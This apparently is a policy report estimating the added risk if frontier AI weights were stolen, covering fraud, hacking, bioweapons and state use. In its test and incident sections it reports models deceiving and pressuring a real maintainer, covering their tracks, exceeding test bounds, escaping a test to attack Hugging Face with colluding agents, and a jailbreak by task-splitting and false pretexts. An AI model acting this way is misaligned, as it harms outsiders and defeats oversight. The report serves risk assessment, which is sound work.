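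Police figures measure fraud losses but not how much AI contributed to them. Heiding and Lermen cite the FBI's figure of nearly $4.9 billion in online fraud losses reported by Americans aged 60 and over in 2024, which covers scams of every kind, whether or not they involved AI.

Providers' controls do not seem to have been much of an obstacle to fraud. Heiding and Lermen tried 40 requests for scam messages on each of six models. GPT-5 and Claude were the least likely to help, but each of the other four complied with at least 70 per cent of one or more types of request. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three widely used content filters, which flagged none of them, probably because each message looked like friendly conversation. Criminals who can already get this help from hosted models have little reason to pay for stolen weights, although account bans may be a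 bigger problem for a gang that tries to automate thousands of conversations.

### What a stolen frontier model would add

A stolen or published model would give senders of mass messages almost no advantage. In the Braunschweig experiment, generic messages written by AI did about as well overall as an old password-reset template. Better writing is unlikely to help much when a message has nothing to do with the recipient.

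AI has more room to improve at writing phishing messages to individuals. In a study by Czybik and colleagues, messages written by a researcher got more than twice as many clicks as those written by AI. But the study used models with no more than 14 billion parameters, and anyone can now download Kimi K3, which is far larger. Czybik and colleagues also found in a small trial that ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets than their models did. Criminals could therefore probably close much of the gap without stolen weights.

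A simplified version of the cost model in Heiding and colleagues' 2024 study gives an idea of what the rest might be worth:

expected profit per message = p × q × m − c

Here p is the chance that the recipient clicks, q is the chance that a click leads to a payment, m is the average payment and c is the cost of the message. Heiding and colleagues use an industry estimate of $136 for m. For q they use 2.35 per cent, the median rate at which legitimate websites turn visitors into customers, because nobody has a good figure for fraud.

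If a stolen model reached the researcher's 24.2 per cent and free models stayed at 10 per cent, each message from the stolen model would bring in 45 cents more (0.142 × 0.0235 × $136). If the stolen model needed the same hardware as Kimi K3, which rents for about $54,720 a month, a gang would have to send about 120,000 personalised messages a month for the extra income to cover the rent. A large operation might manage that, but it could run Kimi K3 on the same chips instead.

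An average payment of $136 greatly understates what a successful phishing message is worth to an attacker who wants to get into a company, where one click may be enough. Even so, better writing might not change the outcome. If each recipient independently has a 10 per cent chance of clicking, 22 messages give the attacker a 90 per cent chance of at least one click. If the chance is 24.2 per cent, nine messages are enough. Sending fewer messages lowers the risk that someone reports them, but an attacker with a free model would probably get the click too. A stronger model would matter more if the target were one particular executive, because the attacker could not move on to someone else.

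A better model could make the most difference in long conversations. It might stay consistent for longer, detect when a victim is becoming suspicious, and run for weeks without supervision. A gang that ran its own model at full capacity could also pay much less per message than through an API, which might remove the obstacle the insiders described. Police could no longer stop such a scam by raiding a compound full of workers. But most of these changes would come from running any good model privately, which free models already allow. The stolen model would bring them forward by roughly the open-weight lag.

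Even a small percentage increase in fraud could add up to a large sum. If publishing the stolen weights raised older Americans' fraud losses by 1 per cent for a year, they would lose about $49 million more, not counting losses among other victims. The increase could be bigger if criminals have been slow to adopt free models because they are unreliable, and the frontier model is the first they trust to work unsupervised.

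But the stages of a scam that follow the conversation with the victim would stay much the same. One volunteer who clicked in the 2025 test, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. A gang with a better model would still have to get money past banks like his and launder it. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the Braunschweig study's researchers work, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will compromise some accounts and to limit the damage. This would help whether the attacker used a stolen model or a free one.

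The added risk from a theft therefore looks close to zero for mass messages and small for most targeted ones. The risk for long scams is much less certain, because no experiment has compared a frontier model with the best open-weight one over weeks of conversation, or tested whether either could replace the senior staff who persuade victims to pay.

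## Breaking into computer systems

Fraud relies mainly on people's mistakes, but an intrusion can also exploit mistakes in software. The best closed models are further ahead of free ones at exploiting software than at writing convincing messages, so a stolen model could increase the risk of intrusions more than the risk of phishing. How much depends on which part of an attack the thief needs help with.

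The attacker first needs a flaw in the victim's software. It may be a public flaw for which the victim hasn't installed the fix, or a zero-day, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker then needs a working exploit for it. Modern browsers and operating systems have several layers of protection, so an exploit may have to combine several flaws, and few people can write one that does. After getting into one computer, the attacker usually has to move through the victim's network, gaining more access along the way, until they reach something worth stealing or damaging.

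A capable model saves labour at every stage of a break-in. It can read more code than a team of specialists has time for, keep trying when an exploit fails, and carry out a long attack without step-by-step instructions. A gang with three skilled hackers can attack only a few networks at once, but with a good enough model, the limit is how many copies the gang can afford to run.

### The 32-step network test

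AISI tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an attack of 32 steps, from a first look around the network to complete control of it. A model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts. The table also includes Kimi K3's July result.

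| Model | Weights | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | Closed | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, May version | Closed | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 |

(AISI first gave GPT-5.5's result as two in ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.)

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that finished 45 per cent of the time could easily produce three successes in one set of ten and six in another. But the newer Mythos Preview also finished a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. This network includes the kind of computers that run industrial machinery, and no model had finished it before. The April version had got stuck on the network's ordinary office systems. The improvement between versions of the same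 model is therefore probably real. A thief who wanted the strongest copy might need to take a version the developer had not yet given to anyone.

Three months after a closed model first finished the attack, anyone with the hardware could download Kimi K3, which finished it once. On this test, then, a stolen Mythos Preview would mainly offer greater reliability. If the measured success rates are right and each attempt is independent, the May version has an 84 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, while Kimi K3 would need 18 attempts to do as well. The extra attempts hardly matter in a simulation, but on a real network each failure is another chance for someone to notice the attack.

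Real networks are also harder to attack. The simulated ones are small and undefended, and AISI gives the models access to the network at the start, which a real attacker has to obtain. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended companies by itself, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. However, the token limit may have held the models back, since their results were still improving when they reached it. Someone with a stolen copy could let it run longer.

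A stolen model would soon fall behind newer ones. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security task that frontier models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model stolen a year ago could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as those the newest models can handle. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten the trend, so the gap might be larger.

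### Finding flaws and writing exploits

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and rated it Critical for computer security, the level above High. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model is Critical if it can either find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

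The most direct evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and some standard research tools. The experts watched for safety problems but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra could run up to 64 helper copies of itself. It broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it found a flaw in an operating system and used it to gain higher privileges in less than 12 hours.

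Benchmark scores are weaker evidence. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, which asks a model to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. OpenAI suspects this score is inflated because Astra may have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI made a new version of the test using only flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two zero-days.

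*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI. The main test, FrontierCyber, uses real software and devices with no deliberately planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its protections in place.

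That sounds inconsistent with OpenAI's rating, which is about hardened systems, but OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". In Irregular's browser test, for example, the testers had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so Astra's exploit would not have been enough for a complete attack. OpenAI says its own browser attack worked on the official release, but others can't check this because OpenAI hasn't named the browser. Irregular's results alone suggest that Astra would be very dangerous to ordinary systems, but they are weaker evidence of danger to the best-protected ones.

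Astra's progress was also uneven. On Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks, its average success rate was 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests of evading detection, it scored 52 per cent, compared with Sol's 51 per cent. A thief with Astra might find far more ways to break into systems than one with Sol, but would be hardly any better at evading detection.

OpenAI's figures also give some idea of how much its safeguards restrict an ordinary customer. Under the usual safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a basic exploit that proves a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, a setting that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders, it completed 92 per cent. Even with that setting, it completed only 3.5 per cent of requests in a separate test of more advanced security work. Someone with a stolen copy could get round all of these limits.

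Open-weight models were already far behind at writing exploits before Astra, since Kimi K3 wrote none of the most serious ones in the AISI and CAISI test. A stolen frontier model therefore seems likely to help an attacker most with this part of an intrusion, at least until an open-weight model catches up.

### Tests with the filters off

AISI often tests models with the developer's security classifiers switched off, so they run much as a stolen copy would. In late July 2026 it also gave the models access to the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models were supposed to attack only a simulated network. In ten of the runs, they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

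In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

The models may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. OpenAI points out that the instructions named several systems as off limits but did not explain how the models were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task incorrectly, so the model thought it could succeed only by going beyond the simulated network. AISI is not sure whether the models understood that the people they were deceiving were real.

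AISI then built a test to measure this behaviour in Astra. It imitates a hard security exercise with internet access seemingly left on by accident, and other AI models simulate everything Astra can reach. OpenAI reports that Astra took such unauthorised actions in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the instructions ruled out internet use more clearly, the number fell to 2 of 500. A September article in The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reports AISI figures for a pre-release version with OpenAI's security classifiers off. That version completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The OpenAI and AISI figures probably come from different versions of the test.

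These tests measure what a model chooses to do, not how skilled it is, and Astra often considered the possibility that its surroundings were simulated. They still matter for judging a theft, because the models sometimes attacked outsiders without being asked, even with their safety training intact. A criminal who wanted such attacks might therefore get them with little effort, even before removing any refusals. But the same behaviour might expose a criminal who wanted to stay hidden, if the stolen copy attacked someone they had not meant to target. AISI's security staff discovered the July incident because the model's traffic looked suspicious.

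### Two real attacks

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its Claude Code programming tool. It named the group responsible GTG-1002 and was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, says the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for a few important decisions. The hackers got past Claude's refusals by pretending to work for a security company and splitting the attack into tasks that each looked innocent.

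Anthropic could see the requests because they ran through its own service. Over about ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts and warned the victims. It could not have done any of this if the group had been running a stolen copy. The victims would have had to notice the attacks themselves, and might never have learned that several intrusions belonged to one campaign.

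The case also shows the limits of hosted controls, since the group got into some networks before Anthropic stopped it. The group did not need a stolen copy to start the campaign, but having one would have let it continue. Claude's mistakes were another obstacle. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. A stolen copy would make such errors too, though a model from 2026 would probably make fewer.

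AI models carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face without a human attacker. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of models whose refusals it had reduced, and the models got out of the test and into Hugging Face's servers. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

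These models, which had few refusals, broke into a real technology company. A thief who could remove the refusals from a similar model would have a comparable tool, and would also choose the target. The attack is a less useful guide to what a small gang could do, because few gangs could run 700 agents at once.

The incident also shows how hard such an attack can be to trace. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the company realised on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI took that long even though it had records of what its models had done. Investigators of an attack by a stolen copy would have no such records.

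### Restricted release and the defenders' head start

Developers of models like these have tried to give defenders the new abilities first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from general release because it considered the model too powerful (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It started a security programme called Project Glasswing at the same time. OpenAI put Astra on general sale with strict safeguards, but gives vetted organisations and individuals access to more of the model's security abilities through a programme called Daybreak.

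Restricted release gives these users a head start in fixing their own software. The head start lasts until the developer gives everyone the same abilities or an open-weight model catches up. AISI's measured lag suggests that catching up would take about four to seven months. If someone steals the weights, the head start ends for the thief's targets as soon as the thief gets the model running, and for everyone if the thief publishes the weights.

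How much harm this does depends on how fast organisations fix their flaws. Suppose that an organisation fixes half of its remaining flaws every *h* months. After *t* months of head start, then:

share of flaws still unfixed = 2^(−t/h)

The table compares a full six-month head start with one that a leak ends after two months. The fixing speeds are invented.

| Time to fix half of the remaining flaws | Unfixed after 2 months (leak) | Unfixed after 6 months (no leak) | Difference |
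|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25% | 2% | 23 points |
| 3 months | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| 12 months | 89% | 71% | 18 points |

A leak makes less difference to the slowest organisations because most of their flaws would still be there after six months without one. But the table may make the middle group look safer than it is, since an attacker often needs only one flaw. Suppose each organisation starts with ten serious flaws that the model can find, and each flaw has the same chance of being fixed in time. Without a leak, the fastest organisation has about a 15 per cent chance of still having at least one after six months. A leak after two months raises that to 94 per cent. For the organisation that takes three months to fix half its flaws, the leak raises the chance from 94 per cent to almost 100 per cent.

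On this reasoning, a leak does the most damage to those who were using the head start well. These tend to be the large technology companies that developers choose for restricted release, whose software runs on everyone else's computers. The calculation leaves out the new flaws that come with every update and assumes that a thief would find the same flaws as the defenders. It also assumes that defenders would not speed up after a leak, though they probably would unless the theft stayed secret.

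A restricted release may make theft or misuse a little more likely, because each new organisation with access adds accounts that someone could hijack. OpenAI lists the compromise of trusted users' accounts among the threats it plans for, and requires extra account security from individual members who use Daybreak Blue. OpenAI can at least cut off a hijacked account.

### Would wider access help defenders more?

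Some people in the security industry would prefer to give everyone strong models quickly. Defenders have advantages when both sides have the same tool. A company can search its own code before release, when attackers can't see it, and can fix each flaw once for all its customers. After Astra broke into the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had it write reports and fixes for their makers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with Daybreak Blue completed every request to find, analyse or fix a flaw. Restricted release keeps this help from many people who need it, such as a volunteer who maintains a small program that thousands of companies use.

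This is a good argument for widening restricted access as fast as vetting allows, but a much weaker one for thinking a theft would be harmless, because the volunteer could not lawfully use the stolen copy and would still be waiting for the developer's permission.

Defenders would also have trouble keeping up even if they had the model, because fixing a flaw often takes longer than finding it. The software's maker has to write a fix and check that it breaks nothing, and then every user has to install it. A hospital may be unable to restart its machines on short notice, and some devices never get updates. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw. ExploitBench gives the model the fix along with the vulnerable code, so Astra's high score, even if inflated, suggests that a thief could quickly turn newly published fixes into attacks on anyone who had not yet installed them. A leak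 might therefore require emergency patching across whole industries.

Hardware would also limit attackers, though fairly loosely. Astra's browser attack took 41 hours. If Astra needed the same hardware as Kimi K3, renting eight B300 chips for that long would cost about $3,100. Running 64 helper copies at full speed would take more chips, but renting ten eight-chip machines would still cost only about $31,000, and a working browser exploit might earn many times that. Hardware would limit a gang more if it wanted to attack hundreds of companies at once. The gang would have to choose its targets, much as it does now with human hackers, while a state with its own data centres could attack far more companies.

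The running cost may also be falling. OpenAI reports Irregular's estimate that each of Astra's successes cost about a third as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token for both. A thief would get the same saving, since a model that uses fewer tokens needs less chip time.

A stolen frontier model would therefore be most useful against organisations with average security, whose defences can stop today's free models but not Astra. The simplest targets are already vulnerable to Kimi K3, and the best-protected ones might withstand both models. Nobody knows how many organisations fall between these two groups. Testing frontier and open-weight models on the same well-defended networks would help to answer this, and AISI says it is building simulated networks with active defences.

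### The warning about encryption

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI had found weaknesses in encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages, bank transfers and stored files secret. Leading AI companies had told the government about "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems now in use, according to the Associated Press's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). The NSA called these discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". It told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to move faster to newer encryption designed to withstand both ordinary and quantum computers.

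The NSA and two other US government bodies said in a joint statement that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Joseph Hall of the company Quantum Secure Encryption also did not take the warning to mean that encryption had failed, but the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda said that it was "not business as usual".

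Outsiders cannot judge how serious the discoveries are, because neither the government nor the companies have described them. Anthropic had published a theoretical result on encryption earlier that week, but a US official said the warning was about something else, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official would not name the companies that had reported the weaknesses.

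If a model did find them, a thief could steal the written discovery, which CBS News mentions as a risk, or steal the weights and ask the model to look for it again. Stealing the document is simpler and does not require the weights. A thief who had only the weights would not have the discovery unless the developer had trained the model on it. The search might take a lot of computing power and expert guidance, or it might be easy for someone who already knew there was something to find, as everyone now does from the NSA's public warning.

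An intelligence service would have the most to gain, because it is likely to have mathematicians to guide the search for a way to break encryption and a store of intercepted data to use it on. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. A head start helps defenders less here than with software flaws, because organisations can change the encryption on future messages but not on copies that someone has already taken.

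## Biological and chemical weapons

Fraud and computer intrusion happen every day, so a better tool for either would eventually show up as higher losses. Very few people have tried to kill large numbers of others with a biological or chemical weapon, but one success, especially with a disease that spreads, could do more harm than years of fraud. Attempts are so rare that it would be hard to tell from the number of attacks after a leak whether the leak had made them more likely, so the evidence has to come from experiments. For example, if a leak doubled the yearly chance of a major attack from 0.5 to 1 per cent (both figures are invented), the chance of ten years without one would fall only from 95 to 90 per cent.

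Unlike most hackers, these attackers also need materials, equipment and hands-on skill, even if they have good instructions for making a weapon, and they have to notice when something has gone wrong. A language model can provide only information and advice, so how much a stolen one would help depends largely on how far advice can make up for missing skill.

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus involved was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the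 internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, as a stolen copy would.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks at the core of the process, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it.

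The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of participants to finish the core tasks without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

The low success rates are more informative. For the three core tasks together, the pooled analysis estimated that AI made success 1.32 times as likely, with an upper limit of 2.35. Since 6.6 per cent of novices succeeded without AI, about 9 per cent would succeed with it, or 16 per cent at the upper limit. Most would still have failed, even though the trial provided a stocked laboratory and did not require them to join the tasks into one continuous process.

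Novices had trouble partly because they could not tell good advice from bad. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn manual work more easily by watching it.

The models are now old. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

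Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both experiments, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That fits the evidence, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

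### Anthropic's thresholds and the Mythos 5 finding

Anthropic uses two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop new weapons.

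Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5 (June 2026) treats the model as having CB-1 abilities. It puts the model below CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2 came from a defensive exercise. Six pairs, each with a PhD biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three pairs without such a specialist beat all three pairs that had one. Expert graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

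In other tests, Mythos 5 rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes went ahead with plans after identifying flaws in them. In a trial where five teams planned a biological attack on paper, every plan had at least one critical gap, and the model helped least with acquiring and producing the agent. Chemists rated its help more highly than biologists did, but they found arithmetic errors and practical obstacles to large-scale production that it could not overcome.

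These findings rest on a small number of people's opinions of written plans, which Anthropic could not test in a laboratory. Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty about CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, objects that the tests behind those conclusions may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The objection applies equally to alarming and reassuring results from such tests.

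The trial by Hong and colleagues and the June finding are compatible because they concern different people and tasks. Hong and colleagues measured what novices could produce by hand, while Anthropic mostly examined what trained people could plan. Anthropic found that the model helped users more if they had more expertise. An expert can discard a bad suggestion that a novice would spend a week pursuing. Mythos 5 is also about a year newer than most of the models in the trial.

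Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 gives significant help is consistent with its statement that the model falls short of CB-2, because a model can speed up a team's specialists without being able to replace them.

CB-1 is harder to reconcile with the trial, since many of Hong's volunteers had roughly the background it describes. Part of the explanation is that Anthropic says it would assume Mythos 5 passes CB-1 unless there were compelling evidence to the contrary, though it finds it hard to be fully confident either way. The trial is some evidence to the contrary for models from mid-2025, but there seems to be no comparable published trial of a 2026 model.

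Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe that such states are making this a priority, or that the risk is higher than for other models on the market.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the weights

Someone who stole Mythos 5's weights would not have its classifiers and could train away its refusals. A developer can avoid depending on either safeguard by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it.

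O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on the full collection of text and the others on filtered versions. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. The milder one used a classifier to put back some that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

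O'Brien and colleagues then asked the models questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but safe to publish. On the version of the test that was hardest to pass by guessing, the filtered models did no better than chance, though they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, as a thief might. The filtered models still resisted this attack after 10,000 steps, while defences added after training usually fail within several hundred.

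Filtering material on biological and chemical weapons out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that could survive a theft. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights, and a little fine-tuning can remove the refusals. With a filtered model, the thief has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such fine-tuning run at about $50. The cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in use, so the same run on a model like Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion at a time, might cost about $750, plus the overheads of a large cluster.

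Good data may be harder to get than chips. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing set of 24,453 documents from a research project whose cost of more than $200,000 also covered test questions. They expect that assembling truly dangerous material would take much more expertise. A state weapons programme has that expertise, but a novice who downloads stolen weights would have to wait for someone else to share a copy with the knowledge restored.

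The experiment has other limits. The models were small, and knowing facts is only part of what would make a model useful to an attacker. The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included the relevant passage, so a thief could connect the model to a library or search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people could use the same search engine themselves, which reduces what the model adds. A strong model might still help a novice understand the material better than they could alone.

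In a follow-up from late 2026, Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with protein sequences instead of ordinary language. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses and stayed about as good at others, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, and this cost only about $80 even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters. This suggests that filtering gives little protection when the missing data is easy to obtain.

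Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering by adjusting the weights at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, undoing this took 20 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing filtering alone, compared with three times as much in a model about a ninth of the size. The trend is promising, but the larger model still needed only about 2 million tokens, which would hardly delay a capable thief.

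Casper and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics. They also note that developers often don't disclose how much they filtered, so outsiders can't easily judge how much protection a stolen model would keep.

Drug companies and universities want a model that is good at biology, which gives developers of closed models another reason not to filter heavily. Mythos 5 scored 56 per cent on a difficult virology test, where experts averaged 22 per cent, so anyone who stole its weights would get a great deal of biological knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise: the provider filters the model and gives trusted users access to a separate database of sensitive material. Someone who stole only the weights would not get the database.

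### Whom a theft would help

A secret theft would most probably help a state, since few others could steal the weights of a well-defended model. A state with a weapons programme already has the laboratories, materials and trained staff to use the kind of help that Anthropic describes. That help would speed up its work and perhaps provide some expertise it lacked. A terrorist group that bought or was given a copy could benefit in the same way, but only if it had its own scientists.

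If the stolen weights were published, they would also reach people who could never have stolen the model. Among them, small groups with scientific training, or a single scientist with access to a laboratory, would probably gain the most. They have some of the practical skill that novices lack, but not the range of specialists that a state can employ. Novices would probably gain much less, at least if the 2025 trial is still a fair guide.

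Publication could still be more dangerous than a secret theft because it could help many more groups. If a secret theft raised one state programme's chance of success by 10 percentage points, it would add 0.1 expected successes. If publication raised the chances of 50 small groups by half a percentage point each, it would add 0.25. These figures are invented, and they don't account for the damage each success would cause, which might be far greater for a state's weapon than for a small group's.

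A frontier model's weights may give novices little help beyond what free models already provide. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that the AI developer ran before releasing its Beam model, comparing how much Beam and Kimi K3 helped novices plan, on paper, how to recreate a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. This is weak evidence because the trial was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The trial also included only novices, and the difference between Kimi K3 and a model like Mythos 5 could matter more for trained teams.

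The advantage from a stolen model could also be short-lived. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by several months, while a weapons project could take years, so most of the work might take place after an open-weight model had caught up. But open-weight models may not catch up in biology as fast as they do in general. If their developers filter out dangerous biology and developers of closed models do not, the gap in this field could last much longer, and so would a stolen closed model's value to a weapons programme.

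## What a rival government would gain

A government able to steal a frontier model's weights probably already has skilled hackers, weapons scientists and AI companies. It might therefore learn less from the model than a gang or a terrorist group would, but it could use the model on a far larger scale and perhaps build its own next models sooner. Most of the debate concerns China, whose AI companies come closest to matching the leading American ones.

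### Secrecy and what it costs

A state would probably keep a theft secret, both for the diplomatic and security reasons that Banerjee gives and because the United States might retaliate. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions on Chinese companies that distill American models, according to Shepard and Eastland in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. A government caught with stolen weights could expect at least as strong a response.

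The need to keep the theft secret would limit what a rival government could do with the model. An intelligence agency could run it on isolated computers and tell only a few dozen people. To speed up a whole AI industry, the government would have to let hundreds of company researchers use it, and any of them might reveal the theft. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, could help hide it. If a Chinese model began to resemble Claude, outsiders would probably assume that its developer had distilled Claude, unless it resembled a version that Anthropic had never released.

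An intelligence agency would use a stolen model for much of its reading, since it has more intercepted messages and stolen documents than its analysts can translate or search. It could hardly send them to an American company that keeps records of requests. A private copy of the model would solve that problem, but so would a free open-weight model, so the stolen one would add only better judgement on difficult material. It would probably add even less to mass surveillance, because low running costs matter more than ability when sorting millions of people's messages.

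A rival government would gain more in computer intrusion. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief apparently from early 2025, describes how Chinese hackers could use a stolen model to write malware that avoids detection and to find unknown software flaws.

The same article points out that the Chinese military already uses American open-weight models and would probably use stolen ones too. Officers might hesitate to rely on a stolen model, because a developer that can plant a secret phrase to identify its model might also plant one that makes the model give bad advice, and the thief would have trouble ruling that out. The article also considers the reverse danger, in which Chinese intruders tamper with a model during training so that it passes its tests but misbehaves later, perhaps inside an American defence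 system. The same break-in might allow both theft and sabotage.

### Faster AI research

Suppose a stolen, unreleased model lets a country's researchers work m times as fast for t months. In that time they do what would otherwise have taken them m × t months, so:

months saved = m × t − t = (m − 1) × t

With Banerjee's invented figure of m = 5, six months of use would save 24 months. With m = 1.5, it would save three.

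The multiplier m is the researchers' speed with the stolen model divided by their speed with the tools they already have. If their own models triple their unaided speed and the stolen one would quintuple it, m is only 5/3, and they would do ten months' work in six, saving four months.

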